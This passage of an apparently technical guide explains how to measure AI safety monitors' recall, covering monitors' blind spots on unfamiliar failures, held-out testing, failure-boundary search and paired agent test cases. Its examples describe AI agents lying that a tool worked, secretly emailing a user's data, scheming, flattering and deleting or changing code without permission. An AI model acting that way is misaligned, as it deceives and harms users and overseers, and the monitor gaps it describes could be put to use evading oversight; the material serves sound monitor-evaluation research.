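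Prompts that did better on generated sessions generally did better on realistic ones. This is encouraging evidence that generated sessions can be used to rank prompts, but it doesn't show that recall will be the same on realistic sessions. The score is also a poor measure of performance at the low false positive rates that a large service needs. A monitor that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1%, and 91% of scheming above that, would also score 0.866. In the running example, a 1% rate means about 100,000 false alarms a week.

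### Weighting recall by type

A generated set gives a recall for each type of failure. To combine these into an overall recall, the tester needs each type's share of the failures that occur in use:

overall recall = sum over types of (share of failures × recall)

Suppose an agent service has three types of failure, and a tester generates 100 cases of each:

| Type | Flagged out of 100 | Share of failures in use | Share × recall |
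|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of private data | 95 | 60% | 57% |
| Unauthorised deletions | 70 | 30% | 21% |
| Hidden changes to code | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| Overall | | 100% | 80% |

The weighted recall is 80%, while the plain average is 62%. On a service with 100 failures a week, a tester who used the plain average would expect 38 misses instead of 20. The plain average is too low here because the monitor is best at the most common type of failure. If hidden code changes made up 60% of failures and leaks 10%, the weighted recall would be 43%, and the plain average would be too high.

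The share of each failure type can also change which monitor is better. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini missed many safety violations, while Qwen3-14B missed more of the other two types of failure. Suppose those other two types are equally common in a service. If safety violations made up 80% of all failures, GPT-4o-mini would miss 44% of failures and Qwen3-14B would miss 20%. If they made up only 10%, GPT-4o-mini would miss 26% and Qwen3-14B would miss 41%.

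Uncertainty about the shares is usually a bigger problem than the number of test cases. With 100 independent cases of each type, the standard error of the weighted recall is

√(sum over types of share² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of cases)

which is 1.9 percentage points. Dividing the 300 cases between the types in the best possible way would only reduce it to 1.8. But if hidden code changes actually made up 30% of failures instead of 10%, and the other two types kept their two-to-one ratio, the overall recall would be 67%.

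The most convenient source of shares is the monitor's own record of confirmed failures, but it is biased towards the types that the monitor catches. In a typical week, the monitor in the example flags 57 leaks, 21 deletions and 2 hidden code changes. The code changes make up 2.5% of these recorded failures, and weighting by the recorded shares gives a recall of 87%. Dividing each count by that type's recall corrects the bias, giving 60 leaks (57 ÷ 0.95), 30 deletions (21 ÷ 0.70) and 10 code changes (2 ÷ 0.20). The estimate for code changes is uncertain because one more flagged by chance would raise it from 10 to 15. If the monitor never catches a type, that type's share can't be estimated from the record.

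Recall isn't measured for failure types that aren't on the list. If a tenth of the service's failures are of these types, overall recall could be anywhere from 72%, if the monitor misses all of those failures, to 82%, if it catches them all.

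## What held-out tests miss when the failure is of a new kind

Developers usually test a monitor on cases kept out of its training. This held-out test shows whether the monitor has merely memorised its training cases. But the held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, so they contain the same kinds of failure. If the monitored system later fails in a way nobody foresaw, the recall measured on the held-out cases may not apply.

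### Why more test cases don't help

Let r be the monitor's recall on the foreseen kinds of failure and r0 its recall on all other kinds. If a share e of the failures in real use are of unforeseen kinds, then

recall = (1 − e) × r + e × r0

This is the earlier weighted average over failure types, with all the unforeseen kinds in one group.

A held-out test estimates r, the monitor's recall on foreseen failures. It gives no evidence about r0, the recall on unforeseen failures, because the test distribution contains none. Suppose two monitors each flag 90% of foreseen failures, but one flags every unforeseen failure and the other flags none. They have the same chance of getting any given test score, however many cases the test contains, so the scores can't distinguish them. If 30% of failures in use are unforeseen (e = 30%), the first monitor's recall in use is 93% and the second's is 63%.

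More test cases give a more precise estimate of r, but with r0 unknown, overall recall can be anywhere from (1 − e) × r to (1 − e) × r + e. A developer who has measured an r of 90% and wants to claim 80% recall needs the lower end of that range to be at least 80%, so e can be no more than 1 − 80/90, or about 11%.

### Seven kinds of failure kept out of training

To measure r0, a tester needs failures of a kind absent from the monitor's training data. These are hard to find for commercial monitors, because developers train them on very large collections of safety data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), appeared in May 2026.

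Feng and colleagues fine-tuned several open language models to predict the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Monitors of this sort are called guard models. Their training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each reply was. The labels come from these scores.

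The training data excluded seven kinds of failure. In one, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the tool worked. In another, the assistant secretly calls a tool the user didn't ask for. For example, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant emails the user's conversation log and profile to someone before answering. The other five are jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and "controlling" replies that steer users into harming themselves.

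Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table gives recall for the guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds two detectors of unfamiliar conversations, explained in the next part.

| Kind of failure | Test conversations | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
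| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The paper's average of 38.8% for the guard model includes the familiar failures. The average over the seven unfamiliar kinds is 31.3%.

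If 30% of failures in use are of unfamiliar kinds, overall recall is 0.7 × 90.8% + 0.3 × 31.3%, or about 73%. (The published average would give 75%.) On a service with 100 failures a week, a developer relying on the held-out test would expect about 9 misses, but the monitor would miss 27. Sampling error can't explain this gap, since 784 familiar failures are enough to measure r to within about two percentage points.

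Feng and colleagues attribute the near-total failure on tools to the training data, where tool calls always succeed and the conversations containing them are labeled "safe". The guard model seems to have learned from this that tool calls are harmless. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained six guard models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and all six caught 0.0% of the insecure code.

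The result depends on whether the seven kinds were absent from training. To check, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for each kind in samples of the training data. It flagged matches in less than 3% of the guard models' training conversations for six of the kinds, but in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. Still, the guard model caught controlling replies best, and some of them may have been familiar from training. Without them, the average falls to 23%.

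The average is also very uncertain, despite the benchmark's size. The more than 10,000 unfamiliar failures are of only seven kinds, and recall varies widely between them. Even if the seven were a random sample of all unforeseen kinds, the 95% interval for r0 would run from about 2% to 61%. With e at 30%, overall recall could then range from 64% to 82%.

### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

A guard model judges whether a conversation is safe. Feng and colleagues added detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data, so the monitor could flag a conversation for that difference alone.

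One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained a model to predict the safe conversations, then used its average perplexity on a new conversation as a score. The other uses the guard model's activations at the end of the conversation, a list of numbers h. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance of h from the activations for safe training conversations:

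distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the training activations and Σ is their covariance, which measures how much they vary and which of them vary together. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training conversations hardly vary.

The final score is a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures at a 1% false positive rate. They did not use the seven excluded kinds of failure to choose λ, because those kinds would then no longer have been a fair test.

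Adding both detectors raised average recall on the unfamiliar kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. With e at 30%, that lifts overall recall from 73% to about 75.5%. Recall improved mostly on jailbreaks and scheming, and stayed below 3% on tool deception and insecure code. Perplexity is poor at detecting tool deception because one false sentence barely changes the average over a long conversation.

The gain also varied between models. Adding both detectors to the guard model built on Gemma 2 27B raised its average only from 32.9% to 33.3%. Lowering the threshold is a simpler way to catch more failures. When the Gemma 2 9B guard model flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its published average rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, close to the 45.7% it reached with both detectors at 1%.

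The detectors can also cause many false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised this to 98.4%, and adding the perplexity detector instead raised it to 10.9%.

Suppose 1% of a service's 10 million weekly sessions are harmless conversations in Swahili. The monitor with the Mahalanobis detector would raise about 98,000 false alarms on them, about as many as on all the other sessions. The service's real false positive rate would be about 2%, although the developer had set it at 1%.

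Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% without changing average recall on the benchmark. This repair is easy, but developers have to notice that a new kind of harmless conversation causes false alarms before they can fix it. The benchmark also has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the experiment can't show whether the repaired detector would still detect them.

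### More varied training data

A production monitor trains on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, and that variety might help it recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven excluded kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh.

Some improvement was inevitable because the kinds of failure resemble each other. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To allow for this, the researchers also trained separate guard models, each with one extra kind of failure in its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. If training on everything together beat their combined score, variety itself must have helped.

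| Excluded kind | Original guard model | Any of six models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| False claims about tools | 1% | 28% | 31% |
| Hidden tool calls | 3% | 24% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Scheming | 37% | 58% | 82% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Controlling replies | 83% | 91% | 89% |

Variety has a large benefit only for hidden tool calls and scheming, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on it. That conclusion may be too pessimistic. The single model roughly matched the six models, even though each of the six had its own threshold and together they could raise up to six times as many false alarms. The single model's average recall on an excluded kind of failure was 52%, a far larger improvement on 31% than the detectors achieved.

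But the improvement isn't reliable. Insecure code still went almost entirely undetected, and in the largest Qwen model, training on the other six kinds of failure left recall on hidden tool calls at 0.5%.

### How the best monitor changed in a landing test

Unforeseen conditions can also change which monitor is better. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

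- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for a normal approach.
- An input monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects images with values that were extreme or absent in training.
- An internals monitor compares signals inside the network with those it recorded when the network was right.

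The first test used 2,212 ordinary synthetic runway images that the network had not seen. For the second, the researchers corrupted the same images with excess brightness, fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They reported the results using Guerin and colleagues' metrics of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Dividing these by the share of images that the network got wrong or right gives the recall and false positive rates below.

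| Images | Input monitor: recall | Input monitor: false positives | Internals monitor: recall | Internals monitor: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium frosted blur | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strongest fog | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Strongest noise | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On ordinary images, the internals monitor is clearly better than the operating-conditions monitor. It caught nearly as many errors and raised less than half as many false alarms. The operating-conditions monitor caught 23% of errors but also rejected 20% of the images that the network got right. A developer with only this test would probably choose the internals monitor.

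On corrupted images, the input monitor caught more errors in 14 of the 15 combinations of corruption and strength. The corruptions don't alter the aircraft's position or angle, so the operating-conditions monitor can't detect them, and Dario and colleagues left it out of this test.

The input monitor's high recall is less impressive given that it rejected every image in five of the 15 combinations. That is sensible in the strongest noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of images. But in the strongest fog, the monitor rejected nearly every image even though the network was right on 71% of them, so most of its rejections were mistaken.

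Under the strongest noise, the internals monitor did worse than chance, rejecting 46% of the images that the network got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. This is probably because the monitor examines the signals behind each runway that the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing. Dario and colleagues suggest using the input monitor first, then the internals monitor on the images that pass. On ordinary images, all three monitors together caught 48% of errors but rejected 39% of good images.

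### Holding out whole types, sources and generators

A tester can apply the same idea to any monitor that can be retrained or retuned:

1. Group the failures by type, by source and, if a model generated them, by generator.
2. Remove one whole group. Train the monitor and tune its prompt on the rest, and set the threshold on familiar safe cases.
3. Search the remaining training data for cases that belong to the removed group.
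4. Measure recall on the removed group, put the group back, and repeat with the next one.
5. Do the same with sources of safe cases to measure false alarms.
6. Report the result for every group, with the worst beside the average.
7. Calculate overall recall for several values of e.

Test scores can depend heavily on which groups are held out. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal signals, detect malicious prompts. The data consisted of about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997 on ordinary held-out prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin excluded each dataset from training in turn and tested the probe on it.

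The ordinary test was too easy because many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A probe can score well on them by recognising the dataset, for instance by learning that anything formatted like an office email is safe. Fomin found that a classifier using the same signals could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time.

Excluding one dataset at a time may still leave a similar dataset in training. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain openly harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these when Fomin excluded one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when the whole category was excluded. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, the two methods differed by only about one point. A tester can't know in advance how much the choice of method will matter, so it's worth using both.

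Test cases should also come from models whose outputs were not in the training data, because a monitor may learn one model's habits of phrasing. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) tests classifiers of harmful replies on two benchmarks absent from training, with replies from models that were also absent. Some of those models came out after the researchers had assembled the training data.

Estimating r0 requires test cases in which the mechanism of the failure is new, as well as the setting. Many held-out benchmarks deliberately change less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) changes the scenario, the subject area or the format but keeps the mechanism the same, which suits its purpose of testing whether a fix for a known failure works in new settings.

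An average can hide the datasets on which a probe does badly. Fomin's probe classified 80.6% of prompts correctly, averaged over the excluded datasets, but caught only 42.8% of HarmBench. Which datasets a probe misses also depends on the underlying model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool results, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and a probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer who changes the model should therefore repeat the whole procedure. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which predicts when a security filter has made a mistake, excludes each of 13 datasets in turn and weights them equally so that large datasets don't dominate the average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish the gap between known and new kinds of attack next to the headline score.

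Testers also need to exclude some sources of safe cases, because a threshold that suits one source may not suit another. At one fixed threshold, Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of an excluded set of harmless instructions and 17.4% of an excluded set of office emails.

### How the result moves with e

Once the tester has a range for r0, they can use the formula to work out how much the unforeseen share matters. These figures use the Gemma 2 9B guard model's recall of 90.8% on familiar failures. The columns take r0 from the model's worst excluded kind, the average of all seven excluded kinds, and its best.

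| Share of failures of unforeseen kinds | r0 = 0% | r0 = 31.3% | r0 = 82.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| 30% | 64% | 73% | 88% |
| 50% | 45% | 61% | 87% |

The same calculation helps with choosing between monitors. Suppose monitor A catches 95% of foreseen failures and 20% of unforeseen ones, while monitor B catches 85% and 60%. A catches more failures overall if e is below 20%, and B catches more if e is above 20%.

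The value of e can't come from the held-out test, but a random sample of real failures gives some evidence. The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, says that the chance of meeting a new kind next is about equal to the share of the sample that consists of one-offs. If a tester has 200 failures and 24 of them are the only example of their kind, about 12% of future failures should be of kinds not yet seen. A guarantee is much weaker than the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds with probability 1 − γ for a sample of N:

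error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this is 36 percentage points, so e could be as high as 48%. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting 200 random failures would also take about 20 million sessions. The monitor's own flags can't replace a random sample.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next session contains a failure of an unseen kind. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once it is low enough. Dividing this limit by the failure rate gives an upper limit on e.

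In tests on real sessions with coding agents, which included 538 identified kinds of failure, the method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the limit on the share of sessions with unseen kinds of failure below 10%. At most 21% of the sessions in the collection had failed, so a 10% limit would still allow about half of all failures to be of unseen kinds. The method also needs test sessions from the operating distribution, or from another distribution with known weights. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing reasoning beyond situations missing from a dataset to include those that appear too rarely to be useful.

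Even a good estimate of e goes out of date. Suppose that 70 of a service's 100 weekly failures are familiar, and the developer retrains the system and halves the familiar failures to 35. The 30 unforeseen failures now make up 46% of the total. The guard model's overall recall drops from 73% to 63%, even though it misses only 24 failures a week instead of 27. Attackers can also raise e, because they have an incentive to repeat whatever gets past the monitor.

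### Whether excluded failures resemble real surprises

Researchers can exclude only the kinds of failure they already know about, and a new kind may be quite different. Recall measured on the excluded kinds could therefore overestimate or underestimate the monitor's recall on the new kind.

The held-out score could be too high because even an excluded failure may not be completely new to the monitor. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the language models behind their monitors were probably first trained on general text that described some of these failures. They argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from later training, and the near-zero recall on insecure code supports this. But the earlier training may have helped the guard model with the kinds of failure it caught fairly well, and it would not help with a failure that nobody has ever described.

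It could also be too low for a commercial monitor, because the MOOD training set is intentionally narrow. The experiment with six added kinds suggests that broader training can help considerably. Similarly, Fomin points out that excluding one dataset at a time understates how much performance drops in real use if the datasets were all collected with the same methods. If they don't resemble real traffic, the estimate may be too high or too low.

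The objection is a good reason not to treat 31.3% as the monitor's recall on future failures of new kinds. But it doesn't justify relying on the ordinary held-out test, which in effect assumes that r0 equals r. MOOD gives seven cases in which that assumption was wrong, and in three of them the guard model caught almost nothing. Poor recall on excluded kinds is therefore strong evidence against relying on a monitor, while good recall is only weak evidence in its favor.

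Developers can get closer to testing on real surprises by keeping a frozen copy of the monitor, waiting for incidents of kinds that were unknown when they froze it, and then scoring the frozen copy on them. New kinds may appear slowly, and developers will see only those that somebody noticed. They should also count separately any incidents found through the monitor's own flags.

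## Testing on both sides of the line between failure and safe behaviour

The failure boundary separates cases that fail from cases that don't. Even a poor monitor may catch blatant failures and pass plainly safe cases, so tests far from the boundary often can't distinguish a poor monitor from a good one. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to £100 without approval. Monitor A correctly flags every refund above £100, while monitor B flags only those above £500. Both get a perfect score on refunds of £20 and £10,000, however many the tester tries, because they differ only on refunds above £100 and up to £500.

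There is some evidence that real monitors often err near the line between failure and safe behaviour. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. The researchers read all 575 of the monitor's errors on standard test sets, and 307 were false alarms. Of these, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools and 25.7% were suspicious inputs that the agent had handled safely. The 268 missed failures were more varied, so tests near the line may expose more of a monitor's false alarms than of its misses.

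### The boundary in numbers and in text

When the inputs are numbers, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway and its angle of approach, each case is a point in a space. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. The boundary is where f changes value. If the system fails on the same input in some runs but not in others, testers can put the boundary where the failure probability is one half.

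Text has no coordinates for locating the line between failure and safe behaviour. Changing one word of a request may make no difference, or it may turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. Testers therefore locate the line with pairs of cases that differ only in one relevant detail, which makes one case a failure and the other safe.

### Bayesian safety validation

For numerical inputs, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a fast statistical model of the system to choose which tests to run. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at an untested point from the results at nearby points. For each input x, it gives a predicted failure probability f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x), which is larger where there are few tests nearby.

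Each round adds three tests, chosen by three rules:

1. **Uncertain regions.** Choose the input with the highest σ̂(x).
2. **The boundary.** Choose the input with the highest f̂(x) × [1 − f̂(x)] + 0.1 × σ̂(x).
3. **Likely failures.** Draw an input at random from the operating distribution, keeping only the region where the model predicts failure.

The tester runs the real system on all three inputs, refits the model and starts the next round. In the second rule, the product f̂(1 − f̂) is 0.25 when f̂ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when f̂ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the rule favours inputs whose predicted probability of failure is near one half. The first two rules also multiply their scores by p(x)^(1/αt), where p(x) is the input's probability in operation, t is the number of the round and α is a constant. The exponent shrinks each round, so tests concentrate on common inputs at first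 and later spread out over the rest of the space.

After the last round, the tester applies the model to a fine grid of inputs and calculates

estimated failure rate = sum of p(x) over grid points with predicted failure ÷ sum of p(x) over all grid points

Here p(x) acts as an importance weight. For two input variables, Moss and colleagues use 250,000 grid points, which is feasible because this step doesn't run the real system. Testing heavily near the boundary doesn't bias the estimate directly, because the tests are only used to fit the model. But if the model misses a failure region, the estimate doesn't include it. For systems that fail at random, Moss and colleagues instead weight the observed results, as in ordinary importance sampling.

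### How accurate the search was

Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems with two input variables and known failure rates. They compared it with other ways of choosing 999 tests, fitting the same kind of model each time. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true failure rate.

| How the tests were chosen | One failure region | Two square regions | Three curved regions |
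|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| On an even grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| By the three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

On the first problem, sampling from the operating distribution gave no estimate even after 252,500 runs. The even grid did better, but its estimated failure rate was still 58% off, even though its model classified 99.3% of the input space correctly. This is probably because the model's few mistakes were along the part of the boundary that matters most in operation.

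Boundary tests don't work well alone. On the problem with two square regions, Moss and colleagues tried each rule separately with 90 tests, averaging over five repeats. The boundary rule alone had an error of 94%, since it can keep refining the edge of one region and miss the other. All three rules together had an error of 3.6%, but the uncertainty rule alone did almost as well, at 4.4%.

The combination did find many more failures. About 30% of its tests failed, compared with 4% under the uncertainty rule. That matters because testing whether a monitor catches failures requires examples of them.

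### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. A flight simulator produced each image from two numbers, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed if it did not detect the runway. In 999 simulations, the search found 571 failures and estimated a failure rate of 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 simulations.

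Random sampling would have found about 6 failures in 999 simulations, with a relative error of about 41%. Reducing that error to 10% would have taken about 17,000 simulations. The accuracy of the 0.58% figure is unknown, because nobody had the true rate to compare it with. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on their assumed operating distribution, in which approach angles cluster around 3 degrees. They suggest flying a safe subset of the simulated cases to check the simulator against reality. At the time of the paper, the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

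The case is also simple because it has only two variables. Adding weather, time of day, roll angle and the choice of airport would make six, and a grid with 500 values for each would have about 16 quadrillion points. Moss and colleagues point to other sampling methods for such cases but don't test them on the runway detector.

### Searching for failures that the monitor misses

These experiments have no monitor, but the method extends to one by changing the event. Let a(x) be 1 if the monitor flags input x and 0 if it doesn't. The new event is a missed failure:

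missed(x) = f(x) × [1 − a(x)]

Each run shows both whether the system failed and whether the monitor raised an alarm, so the tester can fit one model to the failures and another to the alarms. The three rules then use the predicted probability of a missed failure in place of f̂. The same grid calculation gives the missed-failure rate by counting only the points where the models predict a failure and no alarm.

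Suppose a detector fails when visibility is below 200 metres, and its monitor flags images when visibility is below 150 metres. The monitor misses the failures between 150 and 200 metres. If 4 in 10,000 images have visibility below 150 metres and 1 in 10,000 has visibility between 150 and 200 metres, the monitor's recall is 80%.

Suppose the fitted model puts the failure boundary at 210 metres instead of 200, and the extra 10 metres contain 0.3 images in 10,000. The estimated failure rate rises from 5 to 5.3 in 10,000, an error of 6%, while the estimated missed-failure rate rises from 1 to 1.3, an error of 30%. When the missed failures lie in a thin band next to the boundary, estimating their number requires locating the boundary much more precisely than estimating the failure rate does. A monitor may also miss failures far from the boundary, so the tester still needs the uncertainty rule.

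### Paired cases for agents

One way to make a pair of test cases for an agent is to change a fact that determines whether an action is allowed. *AgentBoundary* (2026) does this with families of four tasks that share tools and a workflow but differ in the facts that authorise or forbid the action. The agent sees those facts but not the intended label. The benchmark counts both unsafe actions and unnecessary refusals.

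Another way is to keep the facts the same and change what the agent does. In an example from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and claims that management has approved it, but the system has no record of an approval. The example has two versions, which are identical up to the agent's decision. In one, the agent tries to share the file, while in the other it checks for approval and asks for authorisation first.

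Both benchmarks test agents, but a tester can give similar pairs of sessions to a monitor. The monitor gets a pair right only if it flags the harmful session and passes the safe one. Suppose that in 100 pairs it flags only the harmful session in 60, both sessions in 25, neither in 10 and only the safe one in 5. Its recall is 85% and its false positive rate is 30%, but it gets only 60 pairs right. A monitor that flags every attempt to share a file and every request for authorisation would have 100% recall but get no pairs right.

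A pair is useful only if the intended change crosses the boundary and nothing else relevant has changed. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, show how to check this for code. They made 500 small changes to software, five in each of 100 projects, so that the code no longer did what its documentation described. For example, a scoring program might accept answers with a similar meaning when the documentation requires an exact match. Each project's existing tests had to pass before and after the change, while a new test written for the changed behaviour had to pass before and fail after. The new test also had to pass with only the other four changes present, which showed that they weren't causing the failure.

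### Guards against out-of-date information

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) use pairs of cases to test guards, which are monitors that can block an action. An agent reads a database and plans an action, but someone changes the database before the action takes effect. The guard must decide whether the action is still safe.

For example, an agent plans to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. Publishing becomes unsafe if the validation result changes to "failed", but it is still safe if only an audit counter changes, although the database gives the record a new version number. The first three rows below show how three guards respond, and the last row gives the result for harmless changes across 16 kinds of operation.

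| | Blocks after any change | Blocks if the record's version changed | Rechecks the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now failed | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Audit counter changed | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Unrelated note added elsewhere | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Share of 1,600 harmless changes blocked | 100% | 80% | 0% |

All three guards also blocked the action in all 1,600 cases where the change made it unsafe. A test with only those cases would have given them equal scores, so only the cases with harmless changes showed which guard was better.

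The guard that rechecks conditions looks perfect here, but it checks only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, such as another job starting to use a file just before the agent deletes it. This guard let all five through in every trial. The other two guards blocked three of them, because those three changed the record itself. No guard blocked the remaining two, which changed another table. A guard can therefore correctly judge cases on both sides of a known boundary and still miss an unfamiliar type of failure.

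Scripted pairs can also hide mistakes that the agent introduces. One variant of the second guard used the version number that the agent wrote in its request, instead of the number that the software had recorded when the agent read the database. This variant allowed no unsafe actions when tested with scripted requests, which always gave the right number, but it let unsafe actions through in 4.9% of cases when tested with 3,456 requests from three language models. The models sometimes wrote the wrong number, and the guard let the action through when that number happened to match the changed record.

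### Fifty cases that warrant a warning and fifty that don't

Sun and colleagues studied monitors that decide whether an agent made a choice it should have disclosed to the user. In each of three settings, they gave language models 50 cases that warranted disclosure and 50 that didn't. In the first setting, the code included important behaviour that the task document did not mention. The second used the altered software described above, and the third used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitors did not see the objection.

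The results below are for monitors that received the evidence arranged as a graph of related actions, the researchers' own method.

| Monitor | Unmentioned behaviour: caught | False alarms | Altered software: caught | False alarms | Real sessions: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% | 22% | 86% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% | 20% | 88% | 22% | 58% | 30% |
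| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 16% | 76% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

On real sessions, Luna flagged 84% of the cases that did not warrant disclosure, so its recall exceeded its false positive rate by only 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. GLM-5.3 caught far fewer of the cases that did warrant disclosure, but its recall exceeded its false positive rate by 38 points. A test that included only cases warranting disclosure would make Luna appear to be by far the best monitor.

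Giving the monitors the graph rather than the raw material raised recall in all nine comparisons and lowered the false positive rate in eight. However, the two groups of 50 are not matched pairs, so some monitors may have responded to differences between the groups that are unrelated to disclosure.

The scoring also counts only the yes-or-no answer, so a monitor can get credit for flagging a case for the wrong reason. Luna flagged 86% of the altered projects, but in a separate test where it had to identify the changes, it scored only 0.29 out of 1 for describing them correctly.

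### Whether acting on the alarm would have helped

A monitor can flag a failure correctly but too late for anyone to prevent it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, test for this with simulated robot arms. They save the complete state of the robot and its control software at regular points in each attempt. Later, they restore a saved state and try different responses from it. In one branch the robot carries on, and in another it follows a fixed recovery script, such as releasing its grip and backing away. They ran 128,340 branches from 1,562 attempts.

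In the main test of one robot model, 66 of 481 attempts failed. In 14 of these, carrying on from at least one saved point would have had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. Counting the recovery script as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response met that standard at any saved point, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have helped unless a better response was available.

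Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop and start again after every alarm. In simplified form, acting on alarms is worthwhile if the false positive rate is below

break-even rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × d × s ÷ c

where p is the failure rate, d is recall, s is the average saving from stopping a failed attempt early and c is the average cost of a false alarm. They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset in time.

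One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress. It caught 87.9% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each correct alarm saved about 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets because it ended an attempt that would have succeeded. With a failure rate of 13.7%, the break-even false positive rate is 1.0%, but the monitor's was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms wasted more resets than it saved. Even a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would need a false positive rate of no more than about 3% to break even.

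This conclusion depends on how bad a failure is. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, which caused no damage. If each failure also caused damage as bad as one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent that damage, the same calculation would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth acting on.

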